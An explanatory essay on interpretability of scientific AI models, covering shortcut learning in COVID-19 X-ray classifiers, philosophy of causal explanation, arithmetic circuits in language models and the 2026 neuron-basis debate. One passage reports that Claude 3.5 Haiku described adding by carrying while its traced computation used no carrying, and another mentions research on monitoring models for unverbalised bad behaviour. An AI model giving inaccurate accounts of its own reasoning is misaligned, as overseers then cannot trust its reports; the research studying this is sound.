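# How scientific AI models reach their answers: heuristics, causal mechanisms and ways to trace them

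## What it means to explain a model's answer

Scientists use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict protein structures, weather, planetary orbits and gene activity, and increasingly to answer research questions in plain words. Most of these systems are neural networks. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers inside the network, often millions or billions of them, by adjusting them until the network's outputs match known examples. The network can then handle new cases. Anyone with a copy can look at the numbers, but they don't reveal how a given question led to a given answer. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, treats this opacity as a main reason why philosophers need to ask what people can learn from AI. The research field that tries to reduce it is called interpretability. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*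 (2025) describes the field's aim as finding the structures inside a network that cause it to make one prediction and not another.

### The chest X-ray models

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups trained networks to spot the disease in chest X-rays and reported high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such models to see what they relied on in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021).

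The problem came from the training data. The 408 images of infected patients came from a public collection assembled from figures in papers and from websites, while the more than 112,000 images without COVID-19 came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, however trivial, therefore separated the infected patients from the rest perfectly. The networks did very well on new images from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

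To find out why, the team drew saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Some maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted the edges of the image, the shoulders, or the markers that label left and right on an X-ray. The team then took one image from a patient with COVID-19 and one from a patient without it, and swapped the markers. The odds of disease that the network gave the uninfected patient rose by a factor of about a million, and those it gave the infected patient fell by a factor of about 280. Moving an uninfected patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, multiplied the odds by about 700. These figures are for individual images, and tiny odds can remain small even after a large increase. But swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect, so the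 markers themselves mattered.

DeGrave and colleagues also tested other explanations for the failure in Valencia. Using simpler networks did not improve the results, and neither did counting as positive only the Spanish images in which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. Janizek recalled in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that changing the network design had little effect, whereas using better data had a large one.

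DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the computer science school at the University of Washington where the team worked, that clinical use of such models was probably "rare or nonexistent", since doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. The problem persisted after those models, however. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, showed that an X-ray's contrast and sharpness, which depend on the machine and its settings, can mislead a network in the same way. Researchers are still working on solutions, and *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* describes several, including a network that uses data on where radiologists look.

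### The model and the world

The X-ray study established two separate things, that the markers changed the networks' answers and that the networks had mostly missed the disease. We can therefore ask two questions about any scientific model. The first is what inside the model caused its answer. Answering it means describing an internal mechanism, the computation that produces the output. The second is whether the model represents what causes the phenomenon. This question concerns a causal mechanism, the parts and interactions in the world that produce the phenomenon, such as a virus inflaming a lung.

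In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) argue that much of the field confuses explaining a model with explaining the phenomenon it predicts. They illustrate the difference with a model that predicts Portuguese pupils' mathematics grades, on a scale of 0 to 20, from their grades in Portuguese. The model takes the difference between a pupil's Portuguese grade and the average, multiplies it by 0.77 and adds 10.46. This calculation is completely transparent, but nobody can tell from it whether better Portuguese makes pupils better at mathematics, since long hours of homework might raise both grades.

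The X-ray networks are an example of the reverse. Once the team had ruled out the obvious alternatives, the collapse in the networks' performance in Valencia was good evidence that they were mostly not tracking lung disease. That evidence did not depend on saliency maps or any other examination of the networks' internals.

In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) conclude from the same distinction that interpretability is about the model, not the world. That seems right as a warning. Looking inside a model may still help a scientist, though, because a model that has learned something true about the world may hold it in a form that people can find. Experiments are needed to show whether a particular model has done so.

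### What an answer may rest on

Suppose a model correctly predicts where Mars will appear among the stars tomorrow night. It could have reached that answer in at least four ways.

The model could have memorised the answer, recalling a training example or one close to it, much as one would look up a date in a table of old observations. For a night missing from the table, such a model can at best return the nearest entry, and its answers get worse the further a case is from the stored ones.

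The model could be using a heuristic, a rule that gets familiar inputs right by relying on a pattern that usually accompanies the answer. "Mars will be slightly further east than tonight" is a decent heuristic and holds about nine nights in ten. But roughly every 26 months the Earth overtakes Mars, and Mars appears to drift west for some ten weeks. The rule then fails night after night, and nothing in the rule indicates when this will happen. Relying on the markers on the X-rays was a heuristic of this kind, which DeGrave and colleagues call a shortcut.

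A model that predicts where Mars appears in the sky could hold a compact description of the planet's orbit. Johannes Kepler found in the early 1600s that a planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and that the square of the planet's period is proportional to the cube of its orbit's size. With this description, a few numbers replace the whole table of observed positions. Once the model also has the Earth's orbit, it can correctly predict Mars's westward drift and its position on nights that nobody observed. But Kepler's laws include neither mass nor force, so they would give Mars the same year even if the Sun's mass doubled.

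Or it could represent the causal mechanism. In Isaac Newton's theory the Sun pulls on a planet with a force

F = GMm / r²,

where M and m are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Kepler's rule about periods follows from this, and the derivation shows what was hiding in it. For a planet much lighter than the Sun, on an orbit whose longer half-axis is a,

T² = 4π²a³ / GM.

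The number that Kepler's description treats as fixed depends on the Sun's mass. Under Newton's law, if that mass doubled, an orbit of the same size would take about 71% as long, so Mars's year would shrink from 687 days to about 486. Newton's law also covers Jupiter's gravity, which pulls Mars slightly off its ellipse.

On an ordinary night all four models may give the same answer. To tell them apart, researchers use an out-of-distribution test, which uses inputs that differ in a chosen way from the training data. The chosen difference determines which models fail. The table fails on a new date, the heuristic fails when there is a westward drift, and the Kepler model fails only when the masses change. Passing the test can also be misleading. DeGrave and colleagues point out that if more men than women had COVID-19 at both the training and test hospitals, a network that could tell a patient's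 sex from the X-ray would detect the disease better than chance at both. They found that networks could indeed tell the sex of patients at hospitals they had not trained on.

Real models need not fall into just one group. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, treats understanding as a matter of degree, ranging from pure memorisation to a compact model of how the parts of a system depend on one another. Freeborn also describes a 2017 experiment in which networks learned completely random labels without an error, which they could only have done by memorising them. Networks of the same design did well on new examples when the labels were real. A perfect score on the training data therefore doesn't show whether a network has memorised the data or learned something more general. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes a similar point about accurate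 prediction in general, which may come from real causal structure, from a stable correlation that nobody can explain, or from an accident of the training data.

### How a network turns an input into an answer

A neural network takes in a list of numbers and returns another. For instance, a black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels enters as 784 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. The numbers pass through a series of layers, each made of simple units called neurons.

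A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and adds its own constant, the bias. It then applies a fixed function to the total, most commonly one that leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, if a neuron with weights of 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 1.5 receives 2 and 3, the total is 1 − 3 + 1.5 = −0.5, so it outputs zero. If it receives 2 and 1, it outputs 1.5. This output is called the neuron's activation. More generally, an activation is any number, or list of numbers, that the network computes internally for a given input. In symbols, a layer with weights W and biases b turns the activations x of the previous layer into σ(Wx + b), where σ is the fixed function. The last layer gives the answer, such as the odds that a patient has COVID-19.

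A network's weights stay the same once training ends, while its activations change with every input. During training, a procedure compares the network's outputs with the right answers and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This procedure doesn't reward a network for having the right reasons. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) says that such models are trained to produce accurate outputs rather than to capture the true mechanism underneath, and that a model can be extremely useful even if its internal picture is physically wrong.

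To illustrate what a network ends up with after training, Freeborn used a one-line formula of cosines and exponentials to define a landscape with a central peak and a crater to one side. He trained a network with two inner layers of 24 neurons on 262,144 points. The network reproduced the landscape as a patchwork of small flat facets, fitted so closely together that they looked curved. Every network with the fixed function described above works this way, computing a linear formula that changes from one region of inputs to the next. The facets can follow almost any shape near the training data, but far outside it the outermost ones continue in straight lines while the cosines in the real formula keep rising and falling.

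Nobody can read a neural network the way they read Newton's law of gravity, where each symbol stands for something, such as a mass, a distance or a force. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that a weight in a network usually has no such counterpart, and that a large weight may raise the answer, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the other weights. In their example, a researcher replaces her one-line model of school grades with a three-layer network that uses every available fact about the pupils. The average squared error falls from 16.0 to 8.9, but she can no longer say what any single number in the model means. Neurons can be just as hard to interpret. For example, one neuron in an image network responded to the heads of cats, the bodies of cars, and bees.

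### Correlation and intervention

If the parts of a network carry no labels, a reasonable first step is to record which activations rise and fall with which properties of the input. These correlations alone don't show that the activations cause the model's answer.

Air pressure drives both barometer readings and storms, so a storm often follows a falling barometer even though the barometer does not cause it. More observations of this kind cannot distinguish this arrangement from one in which the needle moves the air pressure and the air pressure brings the storm. In both cases, the needle's position would be correlated with storms, and the correlation would vanish among days with the same pressure. The barometer example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. The encyclopedia's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* states the general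 result that any common cause and any chain of this form produce the same pattern of correlations.

An intervention can distinguish a cause from something merely correlated with the effect. If someone pushes a barometer's needle down by hand and no storm comes, the needle was not a cause. The push must not affect the weather except through the needle. If the experimenter checks the air pressure first and sets the needle to match, storms will follow low readings as before, even though the needle doesn't cause them. Drug trials have a related problem, because a patient who swallows a pill also expects to get better, and that expectation may cause the improvement.

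The same reasoning applies inside a network. Researchers often train a simple predictor, called a probe, to read some quantity, such as a patient's age, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. To find out, researchers have to intervene, which means deliberately changing an input or an activation and seeing whether the answer changes. Freiesleben and colleagues cite studies in which researchers changed parts of image networks associated with a recognisable concept and generally did not get the expected effect on the prediction.

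Swapping the markers on the X-rays was an intervention on the input, and the random patches were a control to check whether any pasted rectangle would change the network's output. In one respect, networks are much easier to study than the weather, because a researcher can run the same input twice and change only one number. But the researcher can only draw conclusions about the effects of that change. Replacing a marker on the film changes the network's output but has no effect on the patient's lungs.

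### What philosophers ask of an explanation

Modern discussion of scientific explanation starts with Carl Hempel, who held in the 1940s that to explain an event is to deduce it from a law of nature and the particular circumstances. On his account, we can explain Mars's position next year by deducing it from Newton's laws, the masses of the Sun and Mars, and the planet's present position and velocity.

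Some deductions that fit Hempel's view do not explain their conclusions. If a flagpole is 10 metres tall and the Sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, then, because light travels in straight lines, its shadow is about 17.3 metres long. The pole's height explains the shadow's length. We can also deduce the height from the length, but nobody thinks the shadow explains the pole's height. Similarly, all men who take birth control pills fail to become pregnant, and John Jones takes them, so he will not become pregnant. This argument is sound but explains nothing. Wesley Salmon argued that Hempel had left out causes, because the pole causes the shadow, not the reverse, and the pills do not affect whether Jones becomes pregnant.

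The flagpole problem also arises in AI. A network trained on enough flagpoles and shadows will predict the length of either from the other with equal accuracy, so its accuracy doesn't show which one depends on the other.

*Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2023) describes a later account, interventionism, on which a causal explanation must show how the outcome would have differed under different conditions. A pole's height helps explain the length of its shadow because a taller pole would have cast a longer shadow. The shadow's length doesn't explain the pole's height, because lengthening the shadow in some other way, such as by sloping the ground, would leave the pole unchanged. On this view, an explanation is better if it holds under a wider range of changes. Hooke's law, that a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched,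 fails when the spring is stretched too far. Newton's law of gravity holds over an enormous range of masses and distances, and fails only where the effects of general relativity become important.

Other philosophers, called "mechanists", think an explanation should also describe the components involved and the steps between cause and effect. A randomised trial, for example, can prove that a drug speeds recovery even if no one knows how it does so. Similarly, swapping the markers proved that they mattered to the X-ray networks, but did not show what the layers did with them.

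No account of explanation is generally accepted, and some philosophers hold that certain good explanations are not causal. The interventionist test is probably the most practical for judging a scientific model, because researchers can apply it directly by changing something and checking whether the model's prediction changes as the world would.

### Whether prediction is enough

Some would say that working scientists don't need to explain a model's answers if its predictions are reliable. AlphaFold 2, a network that predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins, has produced more than 200 million predictions. Beisbart reports that a high fraction of them are highly accurate, and suggests that this record makes it seem fair to believe the next one. *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026) also treats protein structure as a case in which an accurate prediction has scientific value in itself. *Can AI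 do neuroscience without understanding?*, an essay in The Transmitter, presents a political version of the argument before resisting it. The United States spends about $200 million a year on its national arts fund and more than $50 billion on its two main science agencies. On this view, the beauty of understanding doesn't explain the difference, and most people will probably be content if they get new drugs without the understanding.

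That essay's reply is that understanding can be applied to new problems. Astronomers predicted the planets' motions for a thousand years with circles upon circles, but Newton's single law also covered falling apples and the tides. A modern network can likewise predict orbits very well without using anything like Newton's law. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) goes further and makes human understanding a basic aim of science. An archive of correct findings that no one can explain would not meet that aim. The argument is partly about control, because people cannot contest or correct what they do not understand. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) raises a related fear of accurate theories that no human mind can follow.

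Experiments on networks will not settle how much understanding matters for its own sake, because that is a question of values. But the case for prediction alone rests on track records, which cover only the conditions in which people compiled them. The X-ray networks had an excellent track record that did not hold for images from Valencia. A track record may be enough when a new protein resembles thousands of old ones. With a new hospital or a new kind of molecule, though, even someone with no interest in explanation has to know what the model's answers depend on and whether that will still be present.

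## Arithmetic in language models: many small rules that add up to the right answer

Arithmetic is a good place to start tracing a model's answers because a sound method is already well known. Children learn to add column by column and carry, which works for numbers of any length. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a large amount of text, so it might have learned this procedure, or it might have memorised sums that appeared in the text. Unlike an orbit, which gravity causes, the answer to 226 − 68 has no physical cause, so researchers can concentrate on the model's internal mechanism.

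Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found neither carrying nor a table of memorised sums. They worked mainly on Llama3-8B, which Meta released in 2024 and which has about eight billion weights. They repeated the work on the larger Llama3-70B and two older models, GPT-J (2021) and Pythia-6.9B (2023). All four are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may well do arithmetic differently.

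### Swapping activations between two problems

Language models read and write tokens, which are words, parts of words or numbers. Llama3-8B represents every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so "226 − 68 =" consists of four tokens. The model keeps a list of activations for each token, and each layer adds to this list through two kinds of component. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a layer of neurons that works on one token at a time. An attention head copies information from one token to another. After the last layer, the model uses the list at the final token, here the equals sign, to give every possible next token a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities.

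To find out which components matter, Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching, which means replacing an activation with the one the model computed for a different input and measuring the effect on the answer. They ran the model on "21 + 17 =" and stored its activations. Then they ran it on "226 − 68 =", but overwrote the output of one component at one token with the stored version and let the rest of the model carry on from there. If the answer depends on that component, some probability should move from 158 to 38. They measured the effect as

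E = ½ × [ (P′(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P′(158)) / P′(158) ],

where P is a probability before patching and P′ the same probability afterwards.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model normally gives 158 a probability of 0.90 and 38 a probability of 0.001, and that patching one MLP changes these to 0.60 and 0.004. The first fraction is 0.003 / 0.001 = 3 and the second is 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5, so the effect is their average, 1.75. A component that makes no difference scores zero. Because the fractions measure relative change, the tiny rise for 38 adds more to the effect than the large fall for 158. The same components ranked highest when the team used logits instead of probabilities, so this oddity was harmless.

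The team patched every MLP and attention head at every token and averaged the effects over many problems that the model gets right. The MLPs mattered more than the attention heads. The first MLP adds basic facts about each number. For example, one of its neurons is active for numbers above 100, and another for numbers ending in 8. Three attention heads copy the first number, the sign and the second number to the equals sign, where the later MLPs use them. The team also trained probes to read the answer from the activations at each layer. These worked well only at the equals sign and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards, which suggests that the MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer.

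### Checking that the parts are enough

Components like these form a circuit, a small set of connected components that accounts for most of a model's behaviour on one task. To test the circuit, Nikankin and colleagues left it intact and ablated the other components, which means removing their contributions. They did this by fixing each component's activation at its average over all the arithmetic problems. An averaged component still contributes what the problems have in common, but nothing specific to 226 or 68.

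The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that remains:

F = (N(circuit) − N(none)) / (N(full) − N(none)).

N is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit that any token gets. N is 1 for the full model because the model gets these problems right. N(none) is the value of N when every component is averaged. If N(none) were 0.40 and N(circuit) were 0.976, again invented figures, faithfulness would be (0.976 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.96.

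The average score for Llama3-8B across the four operations was 0.96. Addition, subtraction and division needed only six of the model's 1,024 attention heads, while multiplication needed 20 to reach 0.90. These scores are less impressive than they sound, because the circuit at this stage still contained every MLP, and the MLPs do most of the computation. N drops below 1 only when another token outscores the correct answer, so a circuit can score well and still give a slightly wrong number, and a score of 0.96 does not mean that it gets 96% of problems right. A different circuit might also fit equally well.

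When the team patched neurons one at a time, few had much effect. Keeping the 200 most important neurons in each of the later layers, about 1.5% of the total, and replacing the activations of the others with their averages was enough for high faithfulness. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, so the team then analyzed a separate circuit for each of the four operations.

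### A bag of heuristics

When a neuron is active, it adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to the running list at that token. Researchers can therefore see both which problems activate a neuron and which answers it makes more likely. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each important neuron's activation for all pairs of numbers up to 300, and many of the plots showed simple patterns. One neuron in layer 24 is strongly active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180. They also converted a neuron's fixed list directly into token scores to see which answers it makes more likely. For one addition neuron in the last layer, the ten highest-scoring numbers were 250 to 259.

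The team sorted the patterns into five types of rule:

| Type of rule | When the neuron is active | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | One of the numbers, or the result, lies in an interval | The result is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | One of the numbers, or the result, leaves a certain remainder | The result is divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | Certain digits appear in certain places | The result ends in 64 |
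| Equal numbers | Both numbers are the same | In subtraction, the neuron favours 0 |
| Several results (division only) | The result is one of two to four unrelated numbers | The result is 4, 5 or 7 |

A few of these rules together can give the answer to 226 − 68, though none can alone. Suppose one rule adds a point to every number between 150 and 180, another to every number ending in 8, and a third to every number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Then 158 gets three points and no other number gets more than two. In the real model, many more neurons contribute, and by different amounts. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules work side by side in no particular order.

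The researchers matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule. A neuron counted as following a rule if the rule applied to at least 60% of the problems that activated the neuron most. The researchers chose that cut-off by judging the mistakes by eye and wrote the list of rules after looking at the neurons, so the 91% depends partly on their choices.

Their removal tests are better evidence. In one, the team set every neuron of one rule type to zero and tested the model on 100 problems to which the rule applied and 100 to which it did not. For example, removing the neurons for "the first number is even" should harm performance on 226 − 68 more than on 227 − 68. On average, accuracy fell by 29 percentage points from 95% on the problems to which the rule applied, and fell less on the others. The model still solved most problems because each one draws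 on several types of rule. In a second test, the team therefore removed neurons from all the rules that applied to a given problem. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons belonging to other rules. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of the relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The labels correctly identified which neurons each problem needed, which would be hard to explain if they were only people's interpretations of the plots.

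Unlike the heuristics in the X-ray networks, which relied on markers unrelated to the disease, these use true facts about the numbers, such as that 158 ends in 8. The model's errors have another cause. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems the model failed with 50 it solved. The failures had more relevant neurons on average, contrary to their initial suspicion that too few rules applied to those problems. But the neurons' total push towards the correct answer was slightly smaller in the failures. This is a fairly weak explanation of the errors, and it doesn't show why the model fails a particular problem.

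The analysis has other gaps. About 9% of the important neurons follow no pattern that the team could recognise, and a person looking for ranges and remainders may miss what the neurons respond to. The models also treat a number such as 226 as one token. A model that reads numbers digit by digit might use a different method, since it would have the separate digits that carrying requires.

### Addition by rotation

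*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, a 2024 successor to Llama3-8B, add two numbers from 0 to 99. They first examined how the models represent a number, then looked at individual neurons.

They gave GPT-J the numbers from 0 to 360 and examined its activations after the first layer. Part of the activations rose steadily with the number, while other parts repeated every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. They added a fourth period of 100, partly because people write numbers in base ten. A point that goes round a circle while moving steadily in one direction traces a helix, so they called the whole pattern a generalised helix. For a number a, they approximated the activations by

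C × [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)],

where C is a fixed table of weights. The square brackets hold just nine quantities, one for the steady part and two for each circle.

Each circle works like a clock face. On a face with ten marks, 36 points to 6, so this face gives the last digit. A face with two marks separates odd from even numbers, and one with a hundred marks gives the number's approximate size. To add 59 to 36, the hand on the ten-mark face moves nine marks on from 6, passing zero and stopping at 5. The hand on the hundred-mark face moves from 36 to 95. The hundred-mark face alone would be enough if the activations weren't noisy, but with noise a reading of "about 95" could easily be 94 or 96. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the models use several circles to avoid such errors, much as people prefer decimal digits to a slide rule.

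To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers replaced a number's activations with the nine-part approximation. Patching in the complete activations raised the logit of the correct sum by up to 8.34, and patching in the helix raised it by up to 7.21. A standard statistical summary with the same number of parts raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial by only 3.09. A helix fitted after shuffling the numbers had no such effect, so having nine parts isn't enough to explain the result.

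They then traced the steps in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for the two numbers to the final token. MLPs 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum. MLPs 19 to 27 then turn that helix into an answer. The missing piece is how the MLPs do the combining. An obvious candidate is the school formula

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

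which turns one angle by another, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this calculation in the network.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

The two findings fit together quite well, although Kantamneni and Tegmark describe Nikankin and colleagues as claiming that models use heuristics instead of a definite algorithm. A neuron that is active when the ten-mark clock face for the sum points to 8 follows the rule "the result ends in 8". A neuron that responds to the two-mark face has a rule about even numbers, and one that responds to the hundred-mark face has a rule about ranges. In GPT-J, the activity of the most important neurons rises and falls with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the neurons' inputs with smooth curves built from those periods, the neurons kept about 75% of their performance.

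The locations also roughly match. In GPT-J, Nikankin and colleagues examined neurons from about layer 17 onwards, where a probe can read the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the model starts to read off a finished sum near that layer. Much of the bag of heuristics may therefore be the last stage of the calculation, in which neurons convert a sum the model has already formed into a token.

Some evidence doesn't fit this picture. Nikankin and colleagues' rules include remainders after division by 3, 7, 11 and 13, and none of the four clock faces repeats at those intervals. The helix for the sum also explains less of Llama3.1-8B than of the other two models. The helix did worse than the statistical summary on multiplication by 1.5 and division by 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark say that rotation could be one of several methods the models use.

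The remaining disagreement is about whether the model forms the sum as an intermediate result or only gathers many independent hints about it. For addition in GPT-J, the evidence for an intermediate result seems strong because patching in the helix for the sum has such a large effect. In that case, the model has something closer to a compact description of addition than a set of heuristics, since nine quantities stand in for 10,000 separate sums. For Llama3-8B, and for multiplication and division in any of these models, the bag of heuristics is still the better-tested account.

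### Tracing 36 + 59 with an attribution graph

Both teams averaged over many problems. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that the AI company Anthropic developed for tracing how a model reaches one answer to one input. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others, and by how much. A feature is a pattern of activations that corresponds to a recognisable property of the input, such as "ends in 9". Anthropic's researchers used features because they considered single neurons too hard to interpret.

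The first step is to train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs. At each layer, it takes in the model's activations and computes the strength of a very large number of features, setting any below a threshold to zero. The active features at that layer and all earlier layers together predict that layer's MLP output. Training reduces the sum of the squared errors plus a penalty for having many active features, so only about a hundred are active for any one token. People label the features by looking at the texts that activate them.

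Next, the team replaces the MLPs with the transcoder to get a "replacement model". This is a rough copy, and for a small 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of a varied set of prompts. So for the prompt under study, the team adds correction terms, called error nodes, equal to the difference between the MLPs' real outputs and the transcoder's imitations of them. It also fixes some scaling factors and the pattern of which tokens the attention heads copy from at their values in the original model. The replacement model then gives the same outputs as the original on that prompt.

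With these parts fixed, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

influence of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t).

If one feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to the target, it contributes 1. If another has an activation of 4 and a weight of −0.1, it contributes −0.4. If nothing else feeds the target, its total is 0.6, and it activates if that exceeds its threshold. These figures are invented, but the arrows into a feature in a real graph also add up to its total.

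Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. Pruning removes the features that have little influence on the answer. This typically cuts the number of features by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. Researchers then group similar features by hand. Finally, they suppress or boost a group of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

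In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used a transcoder with 30 million features. For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths. On the first, features for the approximate size of each number lead to a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which leads to a feature for sums near 92. On the second, features for the last digits lead to a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

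The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as before and no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations, and learned to add separately, as training adjusted its weights. They give other examples of written reasoning that does not match the computation.

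The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in texts with no plus sign. One was a list of references that included volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature was active where the model had to predict that year. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9 in the original model, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is hard to explain if the model had memorised the reference. The model seems to have a general way of adding last digits that it uses wherever a text requires it.

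Claude 3.5 Haiku's two paths resemble the earlier findings. "Near 92" is a range rule and "ends in 5" is a digit rule, and the hundred-mark and ten-mark clock faces would supply the same two facts. The graph differs from the rotation account in the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. In the graph, the model looks up 6 + 9 in something like a memorised table of one-digit sums instead of using a rotation. The two models may really differ, or the difference may come from the transcoder, which is trained to use few features at a time and could split a smooth rotation into separate entries that look like a table.

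### What an attribution graph leaves out

The graph for 36 + 59 is one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Nobody can interpret the error nodes. Because the method fixes the attention pattern, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. This matters a good deal for the journal example, where the model has to work out that it should add.

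A more basic problem is that the replacement model could reach the same answer as the original model through a different mechanism. Matching outputs on one prompt do not rule this out, so the team tests its graphs by intervening on the original model. In some of these tests, part of the agreement is guaranteed because the procedure holds activations in earlier layers fixed. Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's output, such as 1995 becoming 1998, as the most important evidence.

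Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its priorities. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to research that could help with AI safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models for bad behaviour that they do not put into words.

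### Whether single neurons are meaningful units

Nikankin and colleagues labeled neurons, but Anthropic built its transcoder to avoid labeling them because of an idea called superposition. A network that needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons may spread each concept over many neurons, so that each neuron helps represent several unrelated concepts. That would explain the image neuron that responded to cats, cars and bees. It would also mean that a label such as "results between 150 and 180" describes only one of a neuron's many unrelated functions.

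Several researchers challenged this view in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026) that neurons describe a model's activations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. They also traced circuits directly through the neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list.

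The argument reached a wider public in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published a long essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata argues that the field misread its most famous examples, including some that he had helped to find. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. On this view, a neuron that seems to do unrelated things usually started with one job and extended it. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the audits behind these estimates preliminary, and says that the 90% depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single job.

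According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, since researchers can know what each part responds to without knowing how the parts work together.

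More systematic evidence followed in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's companion paper, argue that people can describe neurons briefly and predict when they will be active. In the one model whose sparsity they tested, keeping only the strongest 7.8% or so of neuron activations for each token raised prediction error by just 2.9%. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need if the same rise in error is allowed. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold, so there is more to explain in a larger model even if each neuron is clear. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises another objection, about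 the choice of test texts, pointing out that researchers took up this work largely to explain unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to the output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in a version of Llama3.1-8B makes the word "John" more likely in two seemingly unrelated contexts, text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and text about the author of the fourth Gospel. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of them are related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that neurons are about as good as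 trained methods for steering a model's behaviour, but usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

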